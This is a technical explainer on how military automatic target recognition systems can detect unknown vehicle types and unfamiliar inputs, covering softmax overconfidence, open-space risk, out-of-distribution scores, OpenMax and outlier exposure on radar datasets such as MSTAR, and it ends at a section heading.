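# How Military Target Recognition Systems Detect Unfamiliar Targets and Inputs

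## Why a recognizer mislabels a target it has never seen

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to identify military objects, such as tanks, aircraft and radar transmitters, from thermal images, laser scans, radar images, intercepted radio signals and other sensor data. The central part of a modern system is the recognizer, a model that learns from labeled examples and then assigns a target type to each new image or signal. Its list of types is fixed after training. Types on the list are called known types, and all others, including many found on a battlefield, are called unknown types. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) observed in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing ATR algorithms assumed the same classes in training and in use. A recognizer built on that assumption puts a known label on every object it processes. Open-set recognition is the attempt to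 classify known types correctly and to report all others as "unknown".

### From sensor to label

Suppose a recognizer was trained on three Soviet-designed vehicles: the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-70 armored personnel carrier and the T-72 tank. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists this trio among the most common test sets in radar research. An aircraft with an imaging radar then passes over a T-62, an older tank that was not in the training data.

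Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017), in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, describe the usual sequence. A detector scans the large radar image and cuts out a small patch, called a chip, around each candidate. The chips can contain trees, cars and buildings as well as military vehicles. A neural network then reduces each chip to features, which are numbers that summarize whatever patterns helped to separate the classes during training. In the network that Wang and colleagues built for ten vehicle types, a chip of 128 by 128 pixels becomes 256 features. The last layer multiplies the features by a set of learned weights for each class and adds a constant. The result is one score per class, the logit. A final formula, softmax, converts the logits into percentages:

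pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and C is the number of classes. Suppose the T-62 chip produces logits of 6 for the T-72, 1 for the BMP-2 and 0 for the BTR-70. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 99.1% for the T-72, 0.7% for the BMP-2 and 0.2% for the BTR-70, so the system reports the T-62 as a T-72 at 99%.

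No step in this calculation tests whether the object belongs to any of the three classes. The percentages have to add up to 100 over the known types, which leaves no probability for anything else, as *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out. The 99% means that the chip resembles a T-72 far more than it resembles a BMP-2 or a BTR-70, which is also true of a T-62. The match with the T-72 may still be poor, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −4, −9 and −10, and the result is still 99.1%. The exponential also turns modest leads into large percentages. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

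Training does not correct this mislabeling, because every training image belongs to a known type and the training procedure raises that type's logit above the others. Xiao and colleagues note that this separates the known types from each other but not from unknown ones. The features that distinguish a T-72 from a wheeled BTR-70 may be the same ones the T-72 shares with a T-62.

An input doesn't have to resemble a known target to be mislabeled as one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that conventional classifiers also mistake unknown classes for known ones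 when identifying drones from their radio transmissions.

### Open space

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal treatment. Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds. It is a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws a flat boundary between classes and leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as a dog. That includes a raccoon, and it includes points arbitrarily far from any dog in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the training data open space, and they measure how much of it a classifier claims:

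open-space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class, and O is the part of S far from those examples. The ratio is the share of the class's region that the training data don't support. Under this definition, open-set recognition means minimizing a weighted sum of open-space risk and ordinary error on the training data. The method proposed with this definition adds a second flat boundary behind the class, so that "dog" covers a slab instead of half of all space.

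The last layer of a neural network is also linear, so each class again has a region of feature space that extends without limit. This explains why the network labels noise as a digit. It explains the T-62 error less well, because the T-62's features may fall among those of the T-72 examples rather than in open space. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) restates the idea as a risk that grows with distance from the training samples, but that distance can be very small for a close relative of a known type.

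Scheirer and colleagues also defined the "openness" of a test, which they calculate from the number of classes used in training, the number that appear in testing and the number to be identified. If a recognizer is trained on three target types and must identify those three in a test that contains ten, the openness is 1 − √(2×3 / (10+3)), or 32%. The formula doesn't account for what the classes look like, so seven unknown types of tank give the same figure as seven unknown types of truck.

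### Radar images and the MSTAR vehicles

Most research on unknown military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works day or night and through cloud. SAR combines microwave echoes collected along the radar's flight path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. In the image, a vehicle appears as a group of bright points, where corners and flat plates reflect the pulse, beside a dark radar shadow. This pattern changes strongly with the viewing angle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) argues that a training set must therefore cover every vehicle type over a wide range of angles in fine steps, and that only simulators can supply so many images. However, recognizers trained on simulated images generalize poorly to measured ones.

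The standard public dataset is MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. The images show vehicles from all sides at a resolution of one foot. The ten vehicles usually used are the three above, the T-62, a second personnel carrier, a scout car, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below horizontal) of 17° and then classifies images taken at 15°. Networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

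That figure overstates their ability. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR chip, in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers had known since 2004 that the background reveals which vehicle is in the image. This also complicates tests of whether a system can reject unknown vehicles, because the vehicle used as the unknown appears on its own patch of ground.

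### What can be unfamiliar

Besides new types of target, a recognizer may receive images of known types that crews have altered with extra armor, fuel drums or a cage against drones. It may also receive images of decoys that imitate a known type, or of civilian trucks that the detector failed to reject. If the sensor fails or degrades, the image chip may be full of noise or show only half a vehicle. Researchers have tested a few of these cases on MSTAR data. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe trials with a BMP-2 other than the one used in training, with added noise, with up to half of the target covered and with coarser resolution.

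A recognizer should label some unfamiliar inputs and reject others. It should label a T-72 with new armor as a T-72, but it should not assign a civilian truck to any of its known target classes. It should also reject a badly degraded image, even if the image shows a T-72. Decoys are the worst case because their makers copy the features the recognizer uses, and the image alone may contain no evidence against the label.

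An input may show an unknown type of target, which is new-class shift (semantic shift in the research literature), or a known type under changed conditions or with different equipment fitted, which is new-condition shift (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so an input can have any degree of each. For example, a T-62 seen from a new angle shows both shifts if the recognizer was not trained on T-62s.

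New imaging conditions can cause many errors even when every target belongs to a known class. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, a newer SAR collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, and tested them at depression angles missing from the training data. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. In another experiment, thirty types had training images at both 15° and 60°, while ten had them only at 15°. Tested at 60°, the network identified those ten correctly 9.0% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the thirty, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. Accuracy on the ten was higher, at 22.4%, when no type had training images at 60°. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of the steep angle as a cue for the thirty. The paper calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the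 published figures count only the labels and don't include the network's confidence scores.

Unknowns also vary in how closely they resemble known types, from near unknowns, such as a tank that looks like a known tank, to far unknowns, such as noise or a handwritten digit. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) tested both kinds on recognizers trained on seven MSTAR vehicles. The recognizers had to reject three held-out types (types left out of training to serve as unknowns), synthetic SAR vehicles, noise, and digits. The basic recognizer had the most trouble with the noise and digits, though one would expect them to be the easiest to reject. Only a version trained to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images rejected them almost perfectly.

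Other detectors do catch far unknowns easily, but sometimes because they react to changed conditions rather than to an unfamiliar type of object. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) used a detector that measures distance from the training data in feature space. It flagged every photograph and every noise image they gave to a SAR recognizer, but also most images of two vehicle types from the training set, seen from a steeper angle. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors for ordinary photographs also reacted largely to changed conditions. Such detectors can catch far unknowns, but they fail when known types change in appearance too.

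Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection treat unfamiliar views of known targets differently. An OOD input comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not its type is known. A T-72 at an unfamiliar angle is therefore OOD, but open-set recognition still requires the label T-72 for it. In practice, the terms are used more loosely. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) surveyed both fields in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* and concluded that most OOD research also aims to detect new classes, so the fields differ mainly in how researchers work. Open-set researchers split one dataset and hold out some of its classes. OOD researchers treat one dataset as known and entirely different datasets as unknown, are freer to train on extra outside data, and cover a wider range of tasks. A different dataset usually differs in camera, background and style as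 well as in class, so a good OOD score may be a poor measure of how well a system distinguishes an unknown tank from a similar known one.

### Measuring rejection

A system needs a score for how familiar an input looks before it can reject anything. The simplest score is the highest softmax percentage. The system gives the label if the score reaches a threshold and reports "unknown" otherwise. A false rejection is a known type reported as "unknown", and a false acceptance is an unknown type given a known label. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

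The scores below are invented, for the recognizer with three types.

| Object | Known type? | Best label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | yes | T-72 | 0.99 |
| BMP-2 | yes | BTR-70 (wrong) | 0.97 |
| T-62 | no | T-72 | 0.96 |
| BTR-70 | yes | BTR-70 | 0.95 |
| T-72 | yes | T-72 | 0.90 |
| Civilian truck | no | BTR-70 | 0.80 |
| Bulldozer | no | BMP-2 | 0.70 |
| BMP-2 | yes | BMP-2 | 0.60 |
| Noise | no | BMP-2 | 0.40 |

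AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, five known and four unknown inputs make 20 pairs. If the known input scores higher in 15 of them, the AUROC is 75%.

The second measure is the false acceptance rate when the system must accept a fixed share of known inputs. Accepting four of the five known inputs requires a threshold of 0.90, which also admits one of the four unknowns, the T-62. False acceptance is therefore 25% at 80% true acceptance. Accepting all five known inputs requires lowering the threshold to 0.60, which raises false acceptance to 75%.

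Research papers usually fix true acceptance at 95%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported an early improvement at that level, cutting false acceptance from 34.7% to 4.3%. Even a 4.3% rate can produce many wrong labels when most objects are unknown. If 10 of 1,000 chips show known types and 990 show something else, the system would report about 43 false targets and 9 or 10 real ones.

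Neither measure penalizes the wrong label on the BMP-2 in the second row, and its high score counts in the system's favor. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) notes this problem with AUROC, which measures only how well a system separates known inputs from unknown ones. The open-set classification rate, introduced by Dhamija, Günther and Boult in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), also accounts for wrong labels. At each threshold, it compares the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly with the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. At 0.90 in the table, these shares are 60% and 25%.

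Dhamija and colleagues also showed how much depends on the threshold. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and used characters of the Devanagari script as unknowns. With plain softmax scores, the network accepted and correctly classified 90% of the digits at a false acceptance rate of 10%, but only 8% of them at a rate of 1%, and none at 0.1%. *GHOST* (2025), which uses the open-set classification rate as its main measure, warns against summarizing the whole curve by the area under it, because a system in operation runs at only one threshold.

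### The first baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest softmax percentage as a detector despite their result with noise. They explain that the percentage is a misleading measure of confidence but can still rank inputs. The digit classifier gave noise 91% on average but gave most real digits more, so the AUROC was 90%. Letters in printed typefaces averaged 92%, with an AUROC of 85%. Results were mixed when the unknowns came from the same source as the known classes, which is closer to the case of a T-62 among T-72s. A text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics had an AUROC of only 75% in detecting five topics left out of training, but two classifiers of Reuters news stories reached 92% and 95% in detecting subjects left out in the same way.

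*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credited the baseline paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and described its method as still hard to beat. According to *COSTARR* (2025), two early and much-cited open-set methods, OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine, performed little better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. Researchers still compare new methods with the highest softmax percentage, and with the highest logit before softmax discards its absolute size.

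## Scores that measure how familiar an input looks

The highest softmax percentage and the highest logit are post-hoc scores, meaning an engineer can compute them from an already trained recognizer. They require no change to its weights and no examples of unknown types, so a small software change could add an "unknown" option to a system in service. Other post-hoc scores combine all the logits or measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. For every score below, a higher value means a more familiar input.

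### Scores from the logits

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed a score that draws on every logit. With the same notation as before, the three scores are:

highest softmax = maxᵢ pᵢ

highest logit = maxᵢ zᵢ

negative energy = log [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)]

The name "energy" comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state. Low energy therefore marks a familiar input, and researchers reverse the sign so the score rises with familiarity.

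The T-62 chip in the earlier example had logits of 6, 1 and 0. The table adds a chip whose logits are each 10 higher, and one that fits all three types equally well.

| Logits | Highest softmax | Highest logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 99.1% | 6 | 6.01 |
| (16, 11, 10) | 99.1% | 16 | 16.01 |
| (6, 6, 6) | 33.3% | 6 | 7.10 |

The first two chips have the same softmax percentage but very different energies. The logarithm of the highest softmax percentage equals the highest logit minus the negative energy. The extra 10 cancels out in this subtraction, leaving about −0.009 for both chips. The chip with logits (6, 6, 6) shows how energy differs from the highest logit. All three classes add to the sum, so this chip scores as more familiar than the T-62 chip under energy, even though its softmax output is one third for each class.

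The absolute size of the logits helps only if unknown inputs tend to produce smaller logits. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, note that the features of unknown images are often weaker overall, and that softmax removes most of this information. Ordinary training also lowers the energy of the known data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* compares two photographs with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, whose negative energies were 11.19 for the known object and 7.11 for the unknown one, a house number. However, a T-62 may produce features as strong as those of a T-72, in which case the size of the logits would not distinguish them.

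### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis score, which *MahaVar* (2026) describes as the foundation of distance-based detection, compares an input's features with the average features of each known type:

score = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the list of features, μ_c is the average for type c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within a type and how they vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a deviation count for less in directions where known examples are more spread out. Suppose one feature typically varies by 3 units within a type and another varies independently by 0.5. An image 3 units from the T-72 average has a squared distance of (3/3)² = 1 if the difference is only in the first feature, and (3/0.5)² = 36 if it is only in the second.

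The formula assumes that each type forms a single cloud around its average. That may be a poor description of a vehicle whose radar image changes strongly with the viewing angle. Nearest-neighbor detection drops the assumption. It stores the features of every training image and, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes, uses the distance from the input to its k-th nearest stored neighbor:

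score = −‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single odd training image would make any input near it look familiar. With a larger k, an input looks familiar only if several training images are nearby. *ASAT* (2025) uses k = 50, the setting of a common benchmark, but that is too large for some radar datasets. If a recognizer has only 41 training images of a vehicle, the 50th-nearest neighbor of any new image of that vehicle must belong to another type.

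No single score works best in all cases. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many of them on small photographs. With convolutional networks, the usual design for classifying radar image chips, scores based on the margins between classes did best on unknowns that resembled the known classes. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the unknowns grew less similar. With vision transformers, a newer network design, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly a few main directions reconstruct the features.

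The Mahalanobis score did well on small photo collections but was unstable on ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 everyday categories, until later researchers rescaled every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances. According to *MahaVar*, this helps because it brings the features closer to the bell-shaped clouds that the formula assumes. Another variant subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole to improve the detection of unknown inputs that resemble known ones.

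### OpenMax

OpenMax was the first widely used method to give a neural network an explicit "unknown" output. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) based it on the observation that a known object produces a typical pattern across all the logits. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logit for great white sharks. *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images* (Giusti, Ghio and colleagues, 2022) found similar patterns in a radar network. Images of the BTR-70 had average logits of 25.9 for the BTR-70, 14.0 for the American M2 infantry fighting vehicle and −19.1 for the M60 tank. OpenMax measures how far a new image's full set of logits lies from the averages for known classes.

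The procedure has six steps, of which the first two take place once, after training:

1. For each known type, average the logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance of each of those images from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
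3. For a new image, measure the distance d to the average of each high-scoring type. The fitted curve converts it into w = 1 − exp(−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ), where τ, λ and κ are the curve's shift, scale and shape. A w near 1 means that the image is too far away to belong to the type.
4. Multiply each of these logits by 1 − r·w. The factor r is 1 for the type with the highest logit and falls in equal steps for the types below it.
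5. Add up everything removed in step 4 and make the sum the logit of a new class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning percentage is below a threshold.

Giusti and colleagues trained their network on 630 radar images of eight vehicle types and held out two others, the 2S1 howitzer and the BMP-2. In one of their worked examples, an image lay 5.53 from the BTR-70 average, close enough for w to be 0, so its BTR-70 logit stayed at 22.38. The image was far from the M2 average, so OpenMax cut its M2 logit from 13.92 to 1.74. The amounts removed from all the logits added up to 14.24, which became the logit for "unknown". This was well below 22.38, so the image kept its BTR-70 label.

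Another image had logits of 20.95 for the M2 and 16.17 for the BTR-70, so softmax gave the M2 a probability of 99%. But the image was about 20 away from the averages for both classes, and w was 0.99 for each. OpenMax reduced the two logits to 0.01 and 2.12 and assigned 39.94 to "unknown", so it rejected the image.

The way OpenMax moves score to "unknown" can also cause errors. Some networks produce large negative logits, and taking a share of a negative logit lowers the total for "unknown", so the system may accept an unknown vehicle. In networks without negative logits, the total can grow so large that OpenMax rejects a known vehicle. Adjusting the scores of fewer types can help, but Giusti and colleagues point out that choosing how many to adjust requires prior knowledge. Their replacement drops the Weibull fit and compares the image's similarity to each type with the similarity among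 the types.

*Open set recognition in SAR images using the Openmax approach* analyzes the same two errors on radar images. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) then tests a modified version of Openmax on the ten MSTAR vehicles. These studies showed that the method could work on radar images but depends heavily on the network and its settings.

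Bendale and Boult originally tested OpenMax on photographs, using a network that classified about 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Their test set had 50,000 photographs of known categories, 15,000 of unknown ones and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns in which networks identify, with near certainty, objects that people don't see. OpenMax gave the right answer for 3,450 more images than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and was especially good at rejecting fooling images. However, Bendale and Boult acknowledged that it will probably not reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one. A T-62 would be such a class for a system trained on the T-72.

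### Setting the threshold

An engineer can set a threshold for any of these scores without any images of unknown types. The engineer first collects images of known types that were not used in training, because a network's scores for its training images are usually too high. The engineer then computes the score of each collected image, sorts the scores and places the threshold so that 5% fall below it. With 1,000 images, the threshold goes just above the 50th lowest score.

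If later images of known types come from the same source, about 5% of them will also fall below the threshold. The sampling error in this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 images and 2.2 for 100. The method works for any score, however crude, because it uses only the ranking of known images.

The known images determine only the false rejection rate. The false acceptance rate depends on the scores of the unknowns, which the engineer has not measured. If the unknowns are noise images that all score below the threshold, the false acceptance rate is zero. If they are T-62s that score just like known vehicles, it is 95%, because 95% of known vehicles pass.

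Even the false rejection rate is predictable only for data similar to those used to set the threshold. Rainey and colleagues set a nearest-neighbor threshold for a false rejection rate of 1%. The actual rate was 1.0% to 1.7% on images like those used to set it, but 45% to 94% with three of their networks on a related set that included lower radar angles.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, show how much the result can depend on which vehicle types are unknown. They trained a network on five MSTAR vehicles, including the BMP-2 and BTR-70, and used the other five, including the T-62 and T-72, as unknowns. The highest softmax percentage separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well. When they swapped the groups and trained on the former unknowns, the separation became much worse, though the best threshold hardly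 changed. They found that threshold using the unknown test images, which an engineer in the field would not have. The swap also changed the network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unknowns, but it does show that a good result on one split of MSTAR is weak evidence about another.

Choosing a method's settings raises the same difficulty. Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax on training images plus a sample of unknown ones. They called this a basic calibration because no experiment can cover everything that might appear.

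### Why distance and uncertainty can mislead

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula or threshold won't solve the problem. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from outside the known types. Both also rely on features the network learned only to tell the known types apart.

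In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify small photographs of aircraft, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on photographs of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because training had not required the network to learn how the two animals differ. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A radar recognizer trained on the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 may fail to detect a T-62 as unfamiliar for the same reason.

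A network can confidently mislabel an unknown object even when the object doesn't look like a known one. When Li and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, it labeled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

Larger networks have the problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues used features from four ImageNet networks to train a linear classifier on both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector would have. The classifier still could not fully separate the two on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. This slightly overstates the result, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But the test favored the classifier in every other respect, and the features were far richer than those of the three-class network.

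The features often contained the information needed to detect the unknowns, but the detector couldn't isolate it. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best exposed a particular set of unknowns raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. Directions that suited one set worsened detection of others, so an engineer without examples of the future unknowns can't tell which to keep. Li and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis score detected unknowns better when they replaced the measured covariance with a cruder one that described the known data less accurately.

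A one-dimensional example from their paper shows how this can happen. Known inputs follow a bell curve centered at 0 and unknown inputs follow one centered at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of −1.5 is farther from the known center than a reading of 1, so it counts as less familiar under a distance score. Yet −1.5 is about 148 times as likely under the known curve as under the unknown one, while 1 is equally likely under both. Identifying unknown inputs requires the ratio of these two likelihoods, but known data can only be used to estimate the first.

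Uncertainty about the label can also mislead, because a network may be unsure about a familiar kind of picture. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is right to be unsure. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of unknown categories, the AUROC of logit scores was around 0.6. Networks also made the reverse error. They were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, as about known objects, and detection was close to guessing. Similarly, a radar classifier trained on the BMP-2 but not the T-62 could be unsure about a half-hidden BMP-2 and confident about a T-62.

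Across 14 networks and three sets of unknown images, the highest softmax percentage accepted an average of 66.5% of the unknown images when it accepted 95% of the known ones. The highest logit and energy scores also each accepted more than 60% of the unknown images on average. Combining distance and logit scores helped on some datasets but not consistently. Li and colleagues extend the criticism to ensembles of networks and to outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make uncertain predictions on a collection of outside images.

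### Whether better recognizers reject better

These scores come with no guarantee, but they may still work well in practice, and training a better classifier appears to help. Vaze and colleagues trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and held out the rest. Across the standard small benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes had a 0.95 correlation with AUROC for rejecting the unknown ones. They suggest this may be because more accurate networks also have more realistic confidence, which makes a low score a better sign that something is wrong.

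Using this finding, they trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied images and with labels that gave the correct class slightly less than full certainty. On the hardest of six benchmarks, the AUROC rose from 57.7% for the old baseline to 83.0% for the improved network's highest logit. The average gain across all six was 15.6 percentage points, of which almost 14 came from better training and less than 2 from replacing softmax with the highest logit. After similar improvements to its training, the leading specialized method differed from this baseline by only 0.03 points on average. This may also explain why OpenMax did little better than a good ordinary classifier in the comparison reported by *COSTARR*.

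The relationship was weaker on ImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues compared networks of very different designs. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones, though it was almost perfect within a single family of networks. Choosing similar unknown categories lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while raising the number of unknown categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. The openness formula would not capture the larger effect of similarity.

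The test on aircraft photographs comes closest to target recognition. A network trained on 50 aircraft types had to reject other types. Using the highest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 90.7% for types that differed clearly from the known ones and 82.3% for closer relatives. This is far better than the result for dogs among cats. Separating 50 similar aircraft requires a network to learn fine details, and some of those details also distinguish aircraft it has never seen. A recognizer trained on many kinds of tank might benefit in the same way, while one trained on a tank, a truck and a howitzer would need fewer such details to tell them apart.

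Li and colleagues found the same upward trend in 54 networks, but above about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, networks with similar accuracy differed widely in their ability to reject unknowns. Much of the difference came from the images used in earlier training. Some of the best networks had first been trained on a larger collection that included the supposedly unknown categories. Vaze and colleagues also noticed this advantage in a vision transformer that did better than expected from its accuracy.

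Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a further exception from Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network. The detectors rejected unfamiliar inputs better as the network's accuracy rose to the level reached by standard training. Rejection then declined slightly for training methods that raised accuracy further through strong regularization, such as blending training images.

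Larger networks have since reduced the errors without removing them. Li and colleagues tested the highest logit with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. A standard network accepted 80% of images from unknown ImageNet categories, while a much larger one trained on images from across the internet accepted 45%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier improved many scores on convolutional networks by using known data alone to identify the main directions of the features and keeping only those. This partly answers the objection that nobody can choose useful directions in advance.

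They also used the geometry of a new network's training features to predict which scores would suit it. Not knowing the best score lowers performance, and their shortlist made this loss 55% to 80% smaller than it was when always using the best single score. But the loss is measured against the best available score, which may itself be poor.

The two sides' measurements conflict less than their arguments. Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers are usually better, on average, at ranking known photographs above unknown ones. But on ImageNet they reported AUROCs of only 73% to 79% for the highest logit, and a detector in that range can easily accept most unknown images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. Li and colleagues found that the ranking can fail completely for particular unknowns, and that this failure can't be predicted from known data.

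Neither group tested radar images. Accuracy on the standard MSTAR test is already close to the maximum. When Lee and Kim swapped the known and unknown vehicles, the highest softmax percentage still separated known from unknown poorly.

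## Training with stand-ins for unknown targets

No post-hoc score can separate a T-62 from a T-72 if the recognizer gives both the same features. Other methods change the training so that the recognizer learns to assign low confidence to objects outside its list of types, or to reject them. Engineers have no images of the unknown types, so they train with stand-ins, which may be unrelated images, images collected where the system operates, artificial images or images of the other known types.

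### Outlier exposure

The best-known method is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. An engineer collects auxiliary images that belong to none of the known types and trains the network on these and the known images together. With pᵢ again the probability of type i and C the number of types, the training minimizes:

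loss = average over known images of [−log p_y] + λ · average over auxiliary images of [−(log p₁ + … + log p_C) / C]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where p_y is the probability of the correct type. It reaches zero when that probability is 100%. The second term is lowest when all types have the same probability, 1/C. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, and accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

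The chip with logits of 6, 1 and 0 from the earlier examples has a loss of only 0.009 if it is a training image of a T-72, but 3.68 if it is an auxiliary image. The minimum loss for an auxiliary image is log 3, or 1.10, so training reduces the T-72's lead on auxiliary images like this one. In use, the system still rejects inputs whose highest softmax percentage falls below a threshold.

An engineer can apply the method to a network that is already trained. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for ten passes through the data, using photographs from the web. The AUROC for new kinds of unknown images rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes, and from 73.1% to 87.9% for one with 100 classes. With the threshold set to reject 95% of the unknown images, the share of known images wrongly rejected fell from 34.9% to 9.5% in the first network and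 from 62.7% to 38.5% in the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025) describes the leading detectors as still largely based on this method.

### Adversarial outlier exposure for radar

Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to radar in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*. Their version needs labeled images of the known types and a large, varied set of unlabeled auxiliary images of other things. Before the network trains on an auxiliary image, the procedure slightly alters the pixels in the way that most disturbs the network's prediction. The network then learns to assign equal probability to every known type for the altered image. The alteration makes it harder for the network to do this by memorizing some superficial property of the auxiliary images.

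The test used SAMPLE, a public set of paired measured and simulated radar images. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* lists the ten vehicle types in SAMPLE. Five of them, including the T-72 and BMP-2, are also among the ten usual MSTAR vehicles, and the other five are American, including the M1 and M60 tanks. In key settings, adversarial outlier exposure nearly doubled detection performance compared with ordinary training. It also did well when all the training images were simulated, which matters because measured radar images are expensive.

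SAMPLE is a narrow test, however, with only 806 image pairs for training and 539 for testing. All are at depression angles between 14° and 17°, and no vehicle appears in more than one variant. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether the recognizer would also reject known vehicles with new equipment or at steeper angles. Inkawhich's doctoral thesis, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (2021), provides some related evidence. Training on worst-case alterations of known targets made radar recognizers more robust to other kinds of noise and to changed operating conditions.

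The method is likely to miss an unknown vehicle that resembles a known type more closely than any auxiliary image does. The pixel changes are small, so they extend each auxiliary image's influence only to very similar images.

### Learning where the system is deployed

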